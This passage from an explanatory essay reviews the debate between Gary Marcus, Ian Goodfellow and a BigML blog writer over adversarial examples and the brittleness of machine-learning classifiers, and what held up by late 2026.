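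The critics also said little about the same weakness in simpler methods. Lipton wrote that nearly all machine-learning methods are open to such attacks, and gave logistic regression (a linear method) and decision trees as examples. Goodfellow had found adversarial examples for every kind of model he had tested, and the most resistant were deep networks with adversarial training. Marcus mentioned in a footnote that older systems had similar problems, such as one that gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". But those systems were also neural networks, so a reader could think that only neural networks had the weakness.

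In April 2019 a writer on the blog of BigML, a machine-learning company, answered Marcus with an example that involves no neural network. Suppose a program must learn to tell men from women using the height, weight and number of pregnancies of eight people. All the men in this group are taller than 70 inches and all the women are shorter, so the program learns the rule "over 70 inches means male". It will call a 71-inch woman a man even if the data show that she has been pregnant.

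This is awkward for Marcus because the rule is as explicit as he could ask for and still produces an absurd answer. He could reply that he wanted systems that also know who can become pregnant. The BigML writer also lumped different failures together, claiming that the adversarial pictures are "more or less the same" as the tall woman, since the training data contained nothing like her. That describes the overturned bus well but the panda poorly, because the panda is almost identical to a picture that the network gets right.

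The critics could also have reported, from Goodfellow's list, that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally. Some of his other points support the critics' case. He wrote that people are not fooled by the same pictures, which is still broadly true, although later experiments found small effects on people. He also reported that several standard remedies had failed, such as averaging the answers of several models or adding noise during training. One of his corrections was that training against attacks could make a model more accurate on ordinary inputs. This was true for handwritten digits, but photograph classifiers defended this way have usually lost accuracy.

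### What held up

Marcus wrote in January 2018 that "despite much active research, no robust solution has been found". Goodfellow had called adversarial examples "a recalcitrant problem" in 2015. Marcus's statement is still true in late 2026, when the best-defended ImageNet network mislabels 29% of attacked pictures.

The BigML writer accepted most of what Marcus said about deep learning's weaknesses, and thought the problems were worse than he had suggested because they affect all of machine learning. The two disagreed over whether researchers were hiding these problems. Marcus had written that in a healthy field "everything would stop" after a discovery like the overturned bus. As evidence of denial, he pointed to a 2015 Nature article in which, in his view, the deep learning pioneers LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton acknowledged almost none of the method's limits.

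The BigML writer replied that such errors surprised almost nobody in the field. Students learn early that a model is reliable only on data like its training data, and by the writer's account the Nature article omitted this because specialists take it for granted. That is a reasonable defence of an article for specialists, but it does not help newspaper readers without that training. The writer conceded that the public should perhaps hear about these limits more often, and added that even subtle changes not meant as attacks can break many models. Mitchell had made much the same point in the New York Times five months earlier.
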